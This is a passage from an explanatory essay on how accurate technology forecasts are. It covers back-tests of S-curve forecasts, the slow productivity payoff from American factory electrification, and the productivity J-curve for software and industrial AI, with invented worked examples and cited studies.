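The peak in error disappeared when the horizon was counted in years. For forecasts made at 5%, the median log error rose over the first few years and then stayed between about 0.7 and 0.9 until year 30, so forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2 to 2.5. This is probably because technologies spread at very different speeds. One may pass its midpoint eight years after the forecast and another forty years after, so their errors peak in different years and the median flattens out.

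Forecasters have to work in calendar years, because nobody can say what percentage of its final level a technology has reached without knowing that level. The researchers could do so only because they had chosen technologies that were already mature. Someone planning for 2040 can learn from the back-test that an error of a factor of two or more is normal, but not whether 2040 will be one of the years when forecasts are most wrong.

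Forecasts made in the middle of a transition were generally more accurate than those made near its start. Averaged over all later levels, the typical error fell from a factor of 2.5 for forecasts made at 5% to 2.1 at 10%, 1.8 at 25% and 1.4 at 50%. However, forecasts of the final level were more accurate from 5% than from 10% or 25%. The researchers attribute this to their broad assumption about the ceiling, which suits a technology at 5% better than one at 25%.

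They also checked whether their ranges contained the actual values as often as they should. Technologies exceeded the upper end too often, so the researchers stretched the ranges by an amount they chose using the same 120 technologies. Leaving out one technology at a time and choosing again barely changed the amount, so it did not depend on any single record.

### Technologies that succeeded

The back-test included only technologies that went on to reach at least 80% of their estimated ceiling. Suppose the salesman in the bakery town had also sold three bakers an electric flour sifter, which they then put in a cupboard. The back-test would have excluded the sifter, but a forecaster looking at early sales of both machines could not have known which one would be excluded.

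The back-test therefore measures errors only for technologies that turned out well, and someone who must also judge whether a technology will succeed should expect to do worse. Wagenvoort and colleagues acknowledge that this selection could make forecasts for other technologies less accurate. Repeating the test on a less heavily filtered set of 154 technologies gave similar results, but the additional records had also passed the 80% requirement, so the repeat test doesn't address the problem. In *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, Tankwa (2026) treats S-curves as regularities in past data, not universal laws, and warns that careless use can make a politically contested process sound inevitable.

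The researchers tested the method on a few energy technologies chosen to be difficult to forecast. One was nuclear power, which grew by about 30% a year during its rapid expansion. Using data up to 1974, the method's median forecast for 2024 was about 11,000 terawatt-hours of useful energy, while the true figure is about 2,500. The forecast using data up to 1984, after the Three Mile Island accident and when the slowdown was already visible, was reasonably good.

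For gas and hydropower, the method erred in the opposite direction, and its forecasts were too low. Each supplied a roughly stable share of the world's energy, so their growth looked finished, but total demand kept rising by about 2% a year and their output climbed above the forecast range. Letting the ceiling grow by 2% a year solved the problem for these two. It would not have worked as well for oil, whose use grew more slowly, or for nuclear power, whose output fell. So even for a mature technology, the ceiling may be moving, and a forecaster has to predict how fast.

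### Costs, which have no ceiling

Cost forecasts are a useful comparison because costs don't level off at a ceiling. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) back-tested cost forecasts for 53 technologies. The method assumes that a technology's cost falls at a steady average rate, with random shocks that have lasting effects.

Two errors add up in a forecast of this kind. The surprises accumulate, which contributes a squared error proportional to the horizon, h. The forecaster has also estimated the average rate of change from a limited record of n years, and any mistake in it repeats every year, which contributes a squared error proportional to h²/n. If a typical surprise is σ, the typical error is

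σ × √(h + h²/n)

With a record of 16 years, the typical error is about 2.2σ for a forecast four years ahead and 5.7σ for one sixteen years ahead. At four years, most of the error comes from surprises after the forecast is made. By sixteen years, error in the estimated trend contributes equally. The total error keeps growing at longer horizons.

Farmer and Lafond found that a formula of this type fitted the real forecast errors well, after they allowed for surprises in one year tending to carry over into the next. Once they adjusted for the forecast horizon and the volatility of each technology's cost, the errors for all the technologies followed the same distribution. Trends sometimes break, and forecasters were slow to notice when American productivity growth did so in the 1990s. The cost records contain several such breaks, but they were not large or common enough to spoil the forecasts.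 For solar modules, the method gave a probability of only about 5% that the price in 2030 would be as high as in 2013.

This is good evidence that error grows the further ahead a forecast looks, and that forecasters can estimate its size in advance. It is not evidence that the middle of a transition is especially hard to forecast. If adoption of a technology depends on its cost, this growing error also affects adoption forecasts, though its effect on the forecast level of adoption may shrink again as adoption approaches its ceiling.

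### Forecasts of events, scored decades later

Most published technology forecasts are statements that something will happen, often with a date, rather than curves. Several researchers have checked how accurate these forecasts were. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, looked at nine attributes of such forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Forecasts over shorter horizons were more accurate.

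That result fits a simple pattern in which error grows as forecasts look further ahead. Fye and colleagues' comparison of methods is more relevant to the idea that endpoints are easier to forecast than paths. They found that expert forecasts named the most events that really happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. They concluded that experts are better at judging whether something will occur than at dating it. But the forecasters chose what to predict, so the experts may have picked safer events.

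*Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on its writer's reading of many old predictions, gives a similar impression. Past futurists were fairly good at predicting what would become feasible, too optimistic about when, and poor at predicting the social consequences. Fye and colleagues, however, found that the forecasts they studied put events too late as often as too early. If they are right, adding a few years to every date would not improve forecasts of this kind.

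Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, scored 423 forecasts for Open Philanthropy. They came from 16 documents, including the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* and NASA's forecasts for space technology. Some were about population, energy or the economy instead of technology. Mullins found no difference in accuracy between forecasts that looked ten years ahead, 11 to 20 years ahead, and more than 20 years ahead.

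The 11-to-20-year horizon, which people sometimes mean by the middle, doesn't appear to be especially difficult, because forecasts in that group did no worse than those in the longest group. But Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast had to be right to within three years and a thirty-year forecast to within nine. Equal success rates under that rule mean that errors in years grew with the horizon, much as Fye and colleagues' result would suggest.

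Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* contains probably the best-known list of technology forecasts, one hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright had eight experts rate the forecasts for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). The panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely. It rated about 80% correct in computers and communication, but less than about half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to steady improvements in the capability and cost of computing, which were already visible in 1967 and gave forecasters a trend to extend.

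In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) estimates that about 45% of the forecasts came true. The panel gave its highest ratings to forecasts such as the widespread use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and its lowest to human hibernation for months or years. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, which Muehlhauser reads as a sign of huge overconfidence. They gave odds of up to five to one, or 83%, to a separate list of less likely innovations, so they presumably thought the main list was likelier than that.

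All hundred forecasts were made in the same year about the same date, 33 years away, so they can't show whether the middle of a transition is harder to forecast than its end. At that distance, accuracy varied greatly between fields and was highest in the field with a long-running trend.

Muehlhauser is sceptical about learning much from any of these exercises. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, he says that the old forecasters rarely stated their confidence, and that nobody knows how difficult their questions were because no one recorded what a simple rule or a layman would have predicted. Fye and colleagues and Mullins compared the forecasts they studied with random guesses, but he finds those comparisons unconvincing. Many forecasts were also too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access"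 would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser notes that, given the growth of the internet, this might have come true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

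## Rebuilding factories around electric motors

Predictions about the spread of electricity through American factories are much easier to score than a prediction about "wide access". Thomas Edison's central generating stations in New York and London began operating in 1882, and manufacturers probably first used an electric motor to drive a machine in 1883. The table shows electric motors' share of the horsepower driving factory machinery and the growth of labour productivity in manufacturing. The energy analyst Warren Devine collected the figures behind both columns in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

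| Year | Motors' share of horsepower | Yearly growth in labour productivity over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| 1899 | 5% | 1.4% |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.3% |
| 1919 | 53% | 1.1% |
| 1929 | 78% | 5.6% |

Electric motors' share of factory power rose from a twentieth to about half in twenty years, while productivity growth, if anything, slowed. It then jumped in the 1920s. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes the same break in total factor productivity, which grew in manufacturing by less than 1% a year for some three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

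### From shafts to single motors

In a steam-powered factory, the engine turned an iron or steel shaft about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts connected this main shaft to shorter shafts, and the shorter shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was running. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) cites contemporary estimates that turning them used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the main shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

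The first electric factories replaced the engine and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts.

Group drive gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, an early example, had 43 motors for perhaps 40 workshops. The owner could shut down one shop while the others ran, and a shop could face in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings off a main building, which would have been very awkward to power with belts. Unit drive put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts.

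Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a factory's output, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost. The larger gains came from changing the building and its layout. Without shafts, a manufacturer could put machines in the order of the work, so that material moved steadily forward through the plant. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter and cheaper, and cranes could lift parts into the machines through the clear space overhead. David and Wright add that factories could now spread out on a single storey. The Government Printing Office fitted in 40 more presses without enlarging its building.

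In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Crocker was summarizing what manufacturers had said at engineering meetings, so the disappointing cases are probably missing.

Unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. Each motor had to be powerful enough for its own machine's heaviest load, whereas the machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once. Nobody counted how many factories used each system, but Devine concludes that unit drive did not become the most common one until after the First World War. In 1901 few machine tools came ready to connect directly to a motor, and as late as 1926 a General Electric engineer thought the choice between the two systems was often difficult.

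Most of the motors in factories in 1919 were probably still turning line shafts. Factory rebuilding followed its own S-curve, which began later than the S-curve for motor adoption, and most of the productivity gain depended on the rebuilding.

### Replacing a factory that still works

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the Stanford economist Paul David gave the best-known explanation of the delay. He blamed the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" built for steam and water power (quoted in Pethokoukis, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, 2023). He also thought the new methods had to wait until enough architects and electrical engineers knew how to apply them. They learned slowly, by working out the details for many kinds of factory in many places.

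To illustrate the replacement argument, again with invented numbers, suppose a steam-powered flour mill supplies the bakery town. Excluding grain, it costs $60,000 a year to run: $50,000 in wages, $2,000 in coal and $8,000 in upkeep. An electric mill with the same output would cost $44,000 a year: $40,000 in wages, $2,000 in electricity and $2,000 in upkeep. But the owner would have to spend $300,000 to build it.

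To compare the two, the owner has to turn the building cost into a yearly one. For a cost K, an interest rate i and a life of n years, the yearly cost is

K × i / (1 − (1 + i)^(−n))

At 6% interest over 25 years, this comes to about $23,500 a year, so the electric mill's full cost is $67,500 a year. The steam mill's building cost doesn't enter the comparison because the owner paid it long ago and can't get it back. The owner keeps the steam mill because it is cheaper by $7,500 a year.

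A company with no mill would choose differently. If a steam mill also cost $300,000 to build, its full cost would be $83,500, so the company would readily build the electric one. Both owners know about electricity, and both decisions are correct.

Now suppose the steam mill's upkeep rises by $500 a year as it ages. Its running cost reaches the electric mill's full cost after 15 years, and the owner switches then. The date is sensitive to things that have little to do with motors:

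| Change | Years until the switch |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Electricity costs half as much | 13 |
| The mill is far from any power line and must spend $6,000 a year on its own electricity | 23 |
| Wages rise by half | 5 |
| Interest is 4% | 6 |
| Interest is 8% | 24 |

Power is a small part of the cost, so cheaper power matters much less than wages and interest. If the owner expects motors and machines to be better or cheaper next year, it may pay to wait even longer.

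Mills of different ages become worth replacing with electric ones in different years, so electric mills would spread over decades even if every owner made the same calculation. A sudden change can bunch the replacements together. When wages rise by half, owners who would have replaced their mills over the next ten years all do so within a year or two.

Real manufacturers seem to have behaved much like this owner. Devine found that few were willing to write off equipment early, and that the power companies had more success with firms putting up new buildings. A shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with electric motors in 1962.

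### What an observer in 1900 could have known

Engineers had been arguing at their meetings since 1895 about unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. By 1904 most observers expected it to be used eventually for nearly all large machine tools, and the engineer G. S. Dunn was confident that it would "soon be adopted for even very small machines". These predictions were right, but the change Dunn expected soon did not come until the 1920s.

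Extrapolation would have led to a similar mistake. Suppose someone in 1900 had Devine's horsepower figures for 1889 and 1899 and drew a logistic curve through them, with a known ceiling of 100% for motors' share. The next table compares that forecast with one made the same way ten years later.

| Year | Forecast from 1889 and 1899 | Forecast from 1899 and 1909 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 48% | – | 25% |
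| 1919 | 95% | 68% | 53% |
| 1929 | nearly 100% | 93% | 78% |

The earlier forecast is too high by more than 20 percentage points in 1909, about 40 in 1919 and more than 20 in 1929. Its error is largest just as motors pass the halfway mark, as the logistic formula predicts when the ceiling is right but the speed is wrong. The later forecast is about 15 percentage points too high both times. Two data points are a thin basis for a curve, and the first is only 16,000 horsepower for the whole country. Still, the forecasts are too high because motors grew faster early on than they did later, whereas forecasts of solar power were too low.

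Some of this error was avoidable. Between 1889 and 1899, the capacity of the steam engines that drove machinery directly rose from 4.6 million to 8 million horsepower. At least two fifths of the 1899 capacity was therefore less than ten years old, and an observer who made the mill owner's calculation would have expected most of those newer engines to stay in use for a long time. Manufacturers also kept buying steam engines, and total capacity rose by another half by 1909.

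The productivity surge was much harder to foresee. Someone who took Crocker's reports at face value might have expected electricity to raise manufacturing productivity by 20 to 30% over several decades. According to the estimates David and Wright use, manufacturing TFP rose by 76% between 1919 and 1929 alone. Even in 1919, when motors already supplied half the horsepower, a forecaster who assumed the next decade would be like the last would have predicted a 12% rise in labour productivity, but the actual rise was 72%.

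The observer in 1900 also could not have known how cheaply factories would be able to buy power. In 1909 most factory motors ran on electricity that manufacturers generated themselves. By 1919 most ran on electricity from power companies, which had grown quickly, helped by large steam turbines and by political changes that freed many of them from regulation by town governments. An engineer in 1900 might have predicted the turbines but could hardly have predicted the change in regulation. David and Wright say factory electrification gained real momentum in 1914–17, when the regional power companies' prices fell substantially after adjusting for inflation.

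### Wages and management after the war

David and Wright think that motors alone cannot explain the 1920s, and they point to a change in the labour market that had little to do with electricity. Immigration from Europe averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914. The war stopped it, and new laws in the 1920s kept it low. After 1920, the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices in general, was 50 to 70% higher than ten years earlier.

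In the mill example, a wage rise of that size is enough to bring the switch forward by ten years. David and Wright argue that higher wages also made employers choosier about whom they hired, and that workers changed jobs less often. Reliable, long-serving employees were worth more in the new factories, where a fault or a careless worker could hold up a fast, continuous flow of material. Employers increasingly wanted people who could read and calculate well enough to learn one routine after another, and American high schools were producing more of them. High investment in the 1920s then gave firms the chance to change their buildings and management together.

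Several patterns in the data fit this account. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions. Output per worker and output per unit of capital both rose, and the industries that gained most on one measure tended to gain more on the other. If firms had only been replacing expensive workers with machines, output per unit of capital would have fallen.

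David and Wright also compare the United States with Britain, where manufacturing TFP growth rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. Wages jumped there too, and electric power spread quickly. Parliament set up a central electricity board in 1926, most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones. But Britain's productivity gain was much smaller. David and Wright attribute this partly to weaker schooling and training, though a comparison of two countries can't confirm that explanation, especially as Britain had lost export markets and had an overvalued currency in the 1920s. The comparison does show that a country that starts later can shorten the delay, and that the same technology can produce productivity gains of very different sizes.

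It is uncertain how much of the American surge came from electricity. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites two studies, one of them David's, that attribute between a quarter and a half of manufacturing TFP growth in 1919–29 to electrification. If they are right, at least half of the surge had other causes, and a perfect forecast of electrification would still have missed that half. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003), a later version of their essay, says that a new technology's impact typically depends on such coincidences of timing.

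### Were the gains really slow?

Later researchers have questioned whether factories were as slow to benefit as David thought. Goldfarb (2005), in *Diffusion of general-purpose technologies*, studied city transit, printing and papermaking, and found that electrification was generally rapid once engineers had a workable electric solution to particular problems in each. Goldfarb therefore attributes the long lags to the technical difficulty of each application rather than to users who were slow to adapt.

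The two explanations overlap. An engineer complained in 1904 that electric drive would make no lasting progress until manufacturers redesigned machine tools around the motor. That redesign was both a technical problem and a reason for factory owners to wait. But under David's explanation, a forecaster needs to know the age of the existing plants and the cost of replacing them, while under Goldfarb's, the forecaster has to guess when engineers will solve a different problem in each industry, which is probably harder.

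*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) challenges the long lag more directly, using data on industries in large urban counties between 1890 and 1940. Early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so factories near a hydroelectric plant had an advantage. The paper compares industries that had needed a lot of power before electrification with those that had needed little, to test whether the productivity gap between them widened more in counties within 70 km of a hydroelectric plant.

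Fiszbein and colleagues found that cheap electricity was already raising factory productivity by 1900. By 1920, productivity in the more energy-intensive industries had risen about 10% relative to other industries in counties near hydropower, compared with counties farther away. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the energy-intensive industries were also using more capital and a different mix of workers. When they compared industries without regard to location, Fiszbein and colleagues found the familiar long lag between electrification and productivity gains. They conclude that the gains came quickly wherever electricity was cheap, but slowly to the country as a whole because most factories did not have cheap electricity.

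This is good evidence that access to power held many factories back, but it doesn't rule out David's explanation. The data cover whole industries in a county, so they don't separate old factories that converted to motors from new ones designed around them. Manufacturers did move to cheap power. When hydroelectric power became available near Niagara Falls in 1895, several factories located there, including the country's largest nut and bolt factory. In the mill example, a county full of new mills would show rapid gains even if the owner of the old steam mill waited 15 years to switch.

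Damron used North Carolina's yearly reports on individual factories to look beyond the county totals. The share of the state's cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Mills that electrified raised their labour productivity by about 10% relative to mills that did not. Damron controlled for each mill's lasting characteristics, so the result does not simply reflect better-run mills electrifying first. Extra machinery and power explained little of the gain, which suggests that it came largely from arranging the work better.

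Mills that ran entirely on electricity were considerably more productive than mills that also kept steam or water power, as we would expect from David's argument. This comparison is weaker because it does not control for other differences between the mills. In other industries, electrified plants produced over 30% more per worker than the rest, but the gain was smaller when Damron followed the same plants from 1915 to 1920. Damron attributes this to established plants being unable to get the full benefit without a major redesign or a new building. The more productive firms may also have been the ones that electrified, which would exaggerate the 30% figure.

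Damron's evidence on which factories electrified supports both sides of the argument. Factories that used water power switched more slowly than those that used steam, which Damron attributes to the money already sunk in water power. Corporations were much more likely to electrify than individual owners and partnerships, mainly because they had more invested, so better access to capital seems to have helped. Factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were also more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 km away, but factories in between were not.

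The national delay was therefore an average over factories in very different positions. In 1905, a forecaster with a map of power stations and a list of factories by age could have predicted which factories would probably switch first. Predicting when most of them would switch required forecasting how fast the power lines would spread and what wages and interest rates would be when they arrived.

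### The comparison with computers

David wrote about electricity to help explain why American productivity was growing slowly in the late 1980s even though businesses were buying computers rapidly. *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of the 1990 article, suggests that people in 1900 might have said that dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics". The first generating stations were about as recent in 1900 as the first memory chips and microprocessors were when David was writing. On this view, his readers should have expected to wait for productivity gains, and part of the delay might come from the statistics, which miss much of what firms spend on reorganizing.

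The parallel between electrification and computing is loose. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that electrification spread faster than information technology and more evenly across the economy. Computers and related equipment also made up a smaller share of the capital stock than electrified machinery had at the same stage. But information technology produced more patents, and its price was falling very quickly, which they saw as a reason for optimism. A forecast that applied electrification's lag to computing would have ignored these differences in speed, price trends and reach.

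David and Wright were more careful with this comparison than some of the people who have since applied it to computers or AI. They found that the American economy had computerized by the late 1980s about as far as manufacturing had electrified by the start of the twentieth century, but they warned against treating the match as a forecast, because the path still depended on private and public decisions that nobody had yet made. In their view, the history showed that it was "still too early to be disappointed" in computers, but not that a productivity surge must come or when.

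## The productivity J-curve

David's remark about dynamos echoed the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The slow rebuilding of factories explains part of such a delay, and the way economists measure productivity may explain more of it. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that firms adopting a general purpose technology put a lot of work into assets that statisticians don't count, such as trained staff and new ways of working. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms build these assets and too high once they use them. A graph of the error dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

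### Output that nobody counts

Economists usually measure TFP by growth accounting, which splits the growth of output into three parts:

g_Y = s_C × g_C + s_L × g_L + g_A

Here g_Y, g_C and g_L are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, s_C and s_L are the shares of income that go to capital and labour, and g_A is TFP growth. Economists can't observe g_A directly, so, as with the bakery's new mixer, they subtract the contributions of capital and labour from output growth and take the remainder. Any output or input that statisticians miss therefore changes the estimate of g_A.

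Syverson (2026) gives an example in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank. If a company pays a team to put up an office building, statisticians count the building as output. If it pays the same team to redesign the organization around AI, they usually record the wages as an expense and count no output. The company appears to get nothing for this labour, so its productivity seems to fall. Once the new organization is running, it helps produce goods as an office building would, but statisticians don't count it among the company's inputs. Its contribution is counted in the remainder instead, so TFP seems to jump.

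Consider a hypothetical company with 100 workers who each make one unit of output a year. For three years, five of them design new processes while the other 95 carry on as before. Then all 100 go back to making goods, and they make 110 units a year for five years, until the new processes are out of date.

| | Before | Years 1–3 | Years 4–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | 100 | 95 | 110 |
| Add the processes built each year | 0 | 5 | 0 |
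| Subtract the processes used up each year | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Corrected output | 100 | 100 | 107 |

The processes cost 15 units of forgone output, which the table spreads over the five years of use. If the processes are worth what they cost, the whole fall from 100 to 95 is mismeasurement, because the five workers were producing the processes during that time. Of the 15-unit rise from 95 to 110, 5 units come from those workers returning to their old jobs, 3 are the cost of using up the processes, and 7 are a true gain in TFP. Measured productivity falls 5% and then rises almost 16%, while true TFP stays level and then rises 7%. Output per worker does reach 110, but TFP has to account for every input, including the unmeasured processes.

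The share of the rise that is a true gain depends on how long the processes last. If they last ten years, they lose 1.5 units of value each year, and the true gain is 8.5 units. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, assume that organizational capital, a firm's accumulated ways of working, loses 40% of its value each year. At that rate the processes would lose 6 units in the first year, and the true gain would be 4. Interest on the money tied up in the processes would reduce the gain further.

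### Why the gap changes sign

Brynjolfsson and colleagues generalize this to a whole economy. They change the growth-accounting equation in two ways. They let investment reduce measured output, because installing new equipment takes people away from making goods, and they raise capital's share of income to include what the hidden assets earn. Subtracting the ordinary equation from the corrected one leaves a formula for the gap. For each kind of equipment, such as software,

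true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_C)

Here z is the price of a unit of software, and λ is what that unit is worth to the company once installed, together with the training and new processes it required. If λ/z is 10, each dollar of software comes with 9 dollars of hidden assets. The second bracket is spending on software as a share of measured output. The third is the growth rate of that spending minus the growth rate of the capital stock. Adding the results for every kind of equipment gives the gap for the economy.

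Suppose companies spend 2% of output on software, λ/z is 10, and software spending grows 8% a year while the capital stock grows 3%. Measured TFP growth is then too low by 9 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.9 points a year. If software spending stops growing, the difference between the two growth rates becomes −3%, and measured growth is too high by about 0.5 points. If both grow 3%, the gap is zero. Companies are still building hidden assets, but the uncounted output and the uncounted input grow at the same rate, so the errors cancel.

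The error in measured productivity growth changes sign near the middle of the transition, which makes forecasting harder. In the bakery town, where 80 bakeries will eventually have a mixer and the growth rate r is 0.4, suppose spending on retraining keeps pace with purchases of mixers. On a logistic curve, yearly purchases grow at a rate of r × (1 − 2N/K), where N is again the number of mixers and K the ceiling, so their growth falls from nearly 40% at first to zero at the midpoint. If the town's total capital stock grows 3% a year, purchases grow faster than the stock until 37 bakeries have mixers, a few months before the midpoint. Until then the statistics understate the town's productivity growth, and afterwards they overstate it. A forecaster who projects measured growth forward from year 10 will tend to be too low, and one who does so from year 18 too high, even if both know exactly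 how mixers will spread.

### Hidden assets and share prices

Since nobody keeps records of the hidden assets, Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer them from the stock market. If investors value companies correctly, a company's shares and debt are worth as much as all its assets, including the hidden ones. Suppose a company owns $100 million of buildings and $10 million of software, and investors value it at $200 million. If the buildings are worth what they cost, each dollar of software accounts for $10 of the company's value, and $9 of that must come from assets missing from the balance sheet.

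One company's market value could reflect a famous brand or a lucky patent, so "The Productivity J-Curve" estimates how market value relates to assets and research spending across American listed companies from 1961 to 2017. Each dollar of assets on the balance sheet was associated with about a dollar of market value, as expected. Each dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with between $1.85 and $2.98, depending on the controls used. Company-level figures for software and hardware were not available, so the paper assumes $10 of market value per dollar of each, guided by an earlier estimate of about $12 for computers. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range from about $4 to $20.

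These are the results in the 2018 version:

| Investment | Value per dollar spent | Error in the measured TFP level | Error in measured TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | about $2 to $3, estimated | almost none | almost none |
| Hardware | $10, assumed | 4.4% too low at the end of 2016 | about 0.2 points too high in 2016 |
| Software | $10, assumed | 18.2% too low at the start of 2017 | 0.86 points too low at the end of 2016 |

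Research needs a lot of unmeasured investment, but American firms have spent steadily on it for decades, so the measurement errors cancel. Software spending was still growing faster than the capital stock, which put it in the dip of the J-curve. Hardware spending had slowed, and the statistics had begun to overstate hardware's contribution to growth.

In the journal version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that corrected TFP was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. In the 2018 version they estimated 22%, so the result is sensitive to their method. It also depends heavily on the assumed $10. If the true figure were $5, the first bracket of the formula would be 4 instead of 9, and the correction to growth would be less than half as large.

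Share prices are also an imperfect measure of hidden assets. They can be high because a company faces little competition or because investors are too optimistic. If investors overpay for companies that own a lot of software, the method treats their optimism as hidden capital and raises its estimate of true productivity. This is most likely to happen when people are excited about a new technology, which is when forecasters most need a reliable correction.

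The corrected figures also don't explain the slowdown in American productivity growth after 2004. Measured TFP growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017, a drop of 1.23 points. Corrected growth fell by 1.68 points, from 2.53% to 0.85%, because counting hidden assets raises growth in both periods but by more in the first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the slowdown remains, and note that their correction assumes each dollar of visible investment brought the same amount of hidden investment throughout.

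They also asked whether AI could explain the slower growth of American GDP, which averaged 2.72% a year in 2000–2007 and 2.17% in 2010–2017. The slowdown amounted to about $107 billion of missing output in 2017. Companies' recorded investment in AI was $26 billion to $39 billion in 2016, so the hidden investment would have had to be 2.7 to 4.1 times as large. They consider that plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when AI spending was much smaller. The calculation shows how much hidden investment the explanation requires, but not whether companies made it.

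### Five countries

Bounfour and colleagues applied the stock-market method to listed companies in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States from 2006 to 2020, estimating organizational capital from companies' overheads. In the United States, software alone made measured TFP growth too low by up to 1.4 percentage points a year. Research, software and organizational capital together made it too low by 1.6 points in 2019. The gap was much smaller in the three European countries, and in Japan it was close to zero except in the early 2010s. Only Britain showed something like a complete J. Its gap for organizational capital reached 0.8 points, then changed sign after 2018, meaning that measured growth became too high.

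They suggest that European and Japanese firms rely on software written in America and avoid costly reorganization. If so, the lack of a dip in those countries isn't reassuring, because firms that don't invest in new processes have no such investment to mismeasure. The difference between countries also means that a forecaster can't use the depth of one country's dip to predict another's, even for the same technology in the same years.

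The study excludes the possibility that companies wasted some of their investment, a weakness that bears on the whole idea of the J-curve. In some cases, including software in France and Japan, the estimated value of a dollar of investment was less than one dollar. Bounfour and colleagues treated these results as anomalies and generally replaced them with the average for all five countries. But investors would also value an asset at less than it cost if the investment had failed. Setting the anomalous values to exactly one dollar left the study's conclusions unchanged, but this check also excludes wasted investment.

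Bijnens, Konings and Putseys (2025), in *Unveiling the J-curve*, used records of transactions between Belgian businesses, rather than share prices, to measure what each firm spent on software, research, design, training and organization. This spending tends to come in bursts, so they compared firms before and after a burst with firms that had none. They found that standard methods understated TFP by about 3% over seven years, while measured TFP grew about 1% a year. The error was largest in small and young firms. They also found that returns on this spending were well above those on ordinary inputs. The study gives better evidence than the stock-market estimates do that the statistics miss something valuable, though it covers only one country.

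### AI in American factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) looks for the J-curve inside factories. McElheran, Yang and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau on surveys covering 2017 and 2021, and linked the answers to performance data for tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. They define AI as any machine-based system that learns about its surroundings and makes predictions or decisions, such as a camera that spots faulty parts, and most of these systems predate chatbots.

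Factories that used more AI were less productive at first. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. A second method, meant to isolate the effect of AI itself, gave a loss of about 44%. McElheran and colleagues think the larger figure applies only to factories whose decision to use AI depended on whether they had people with the right skills. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier productivity did not predict which factories would use AI, so the loss probably didn't arise because weaker factories were more likely to adopt it.

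The early adopters later grew faster. Among younger factories, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, the same difference in AI use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while manufacturing employment fell 1.5%.

The pattern resembles a J, but much of the dip differs in kind from the one in the company of 100 workers. McElheran and colleagues attribute it to real disruption as well as mismeasurement. Factories using AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. Older factories did worst, and about half of their TFP loss came from dropping management practices that had worked well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would count the cost of disruption as part of the price of the hidden asset. That makes sense for time spent moving machines, but it is hard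 to see how abandoning a good management practice adds to a company's assets.

McElheran and colleagues did not know when each factory started using AI, and their performance data ended in 2022, so they could not determine when the gains overtook the losses. An earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* described the results as causal evidence of J-curve-shaped returns. The later version describes them as consistent with a J-curve, which is closer to what such data can support.

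### Telling a dip from a failure

A technology that will eventually raise productivity can look the same during the dip as one that won't. Suppose three companies with 100 workers each assign five of them to work on new processes for three years.

| Company | Yearly output, years 1–3 | Yearly output, years 4–8 | Total gain or loss |
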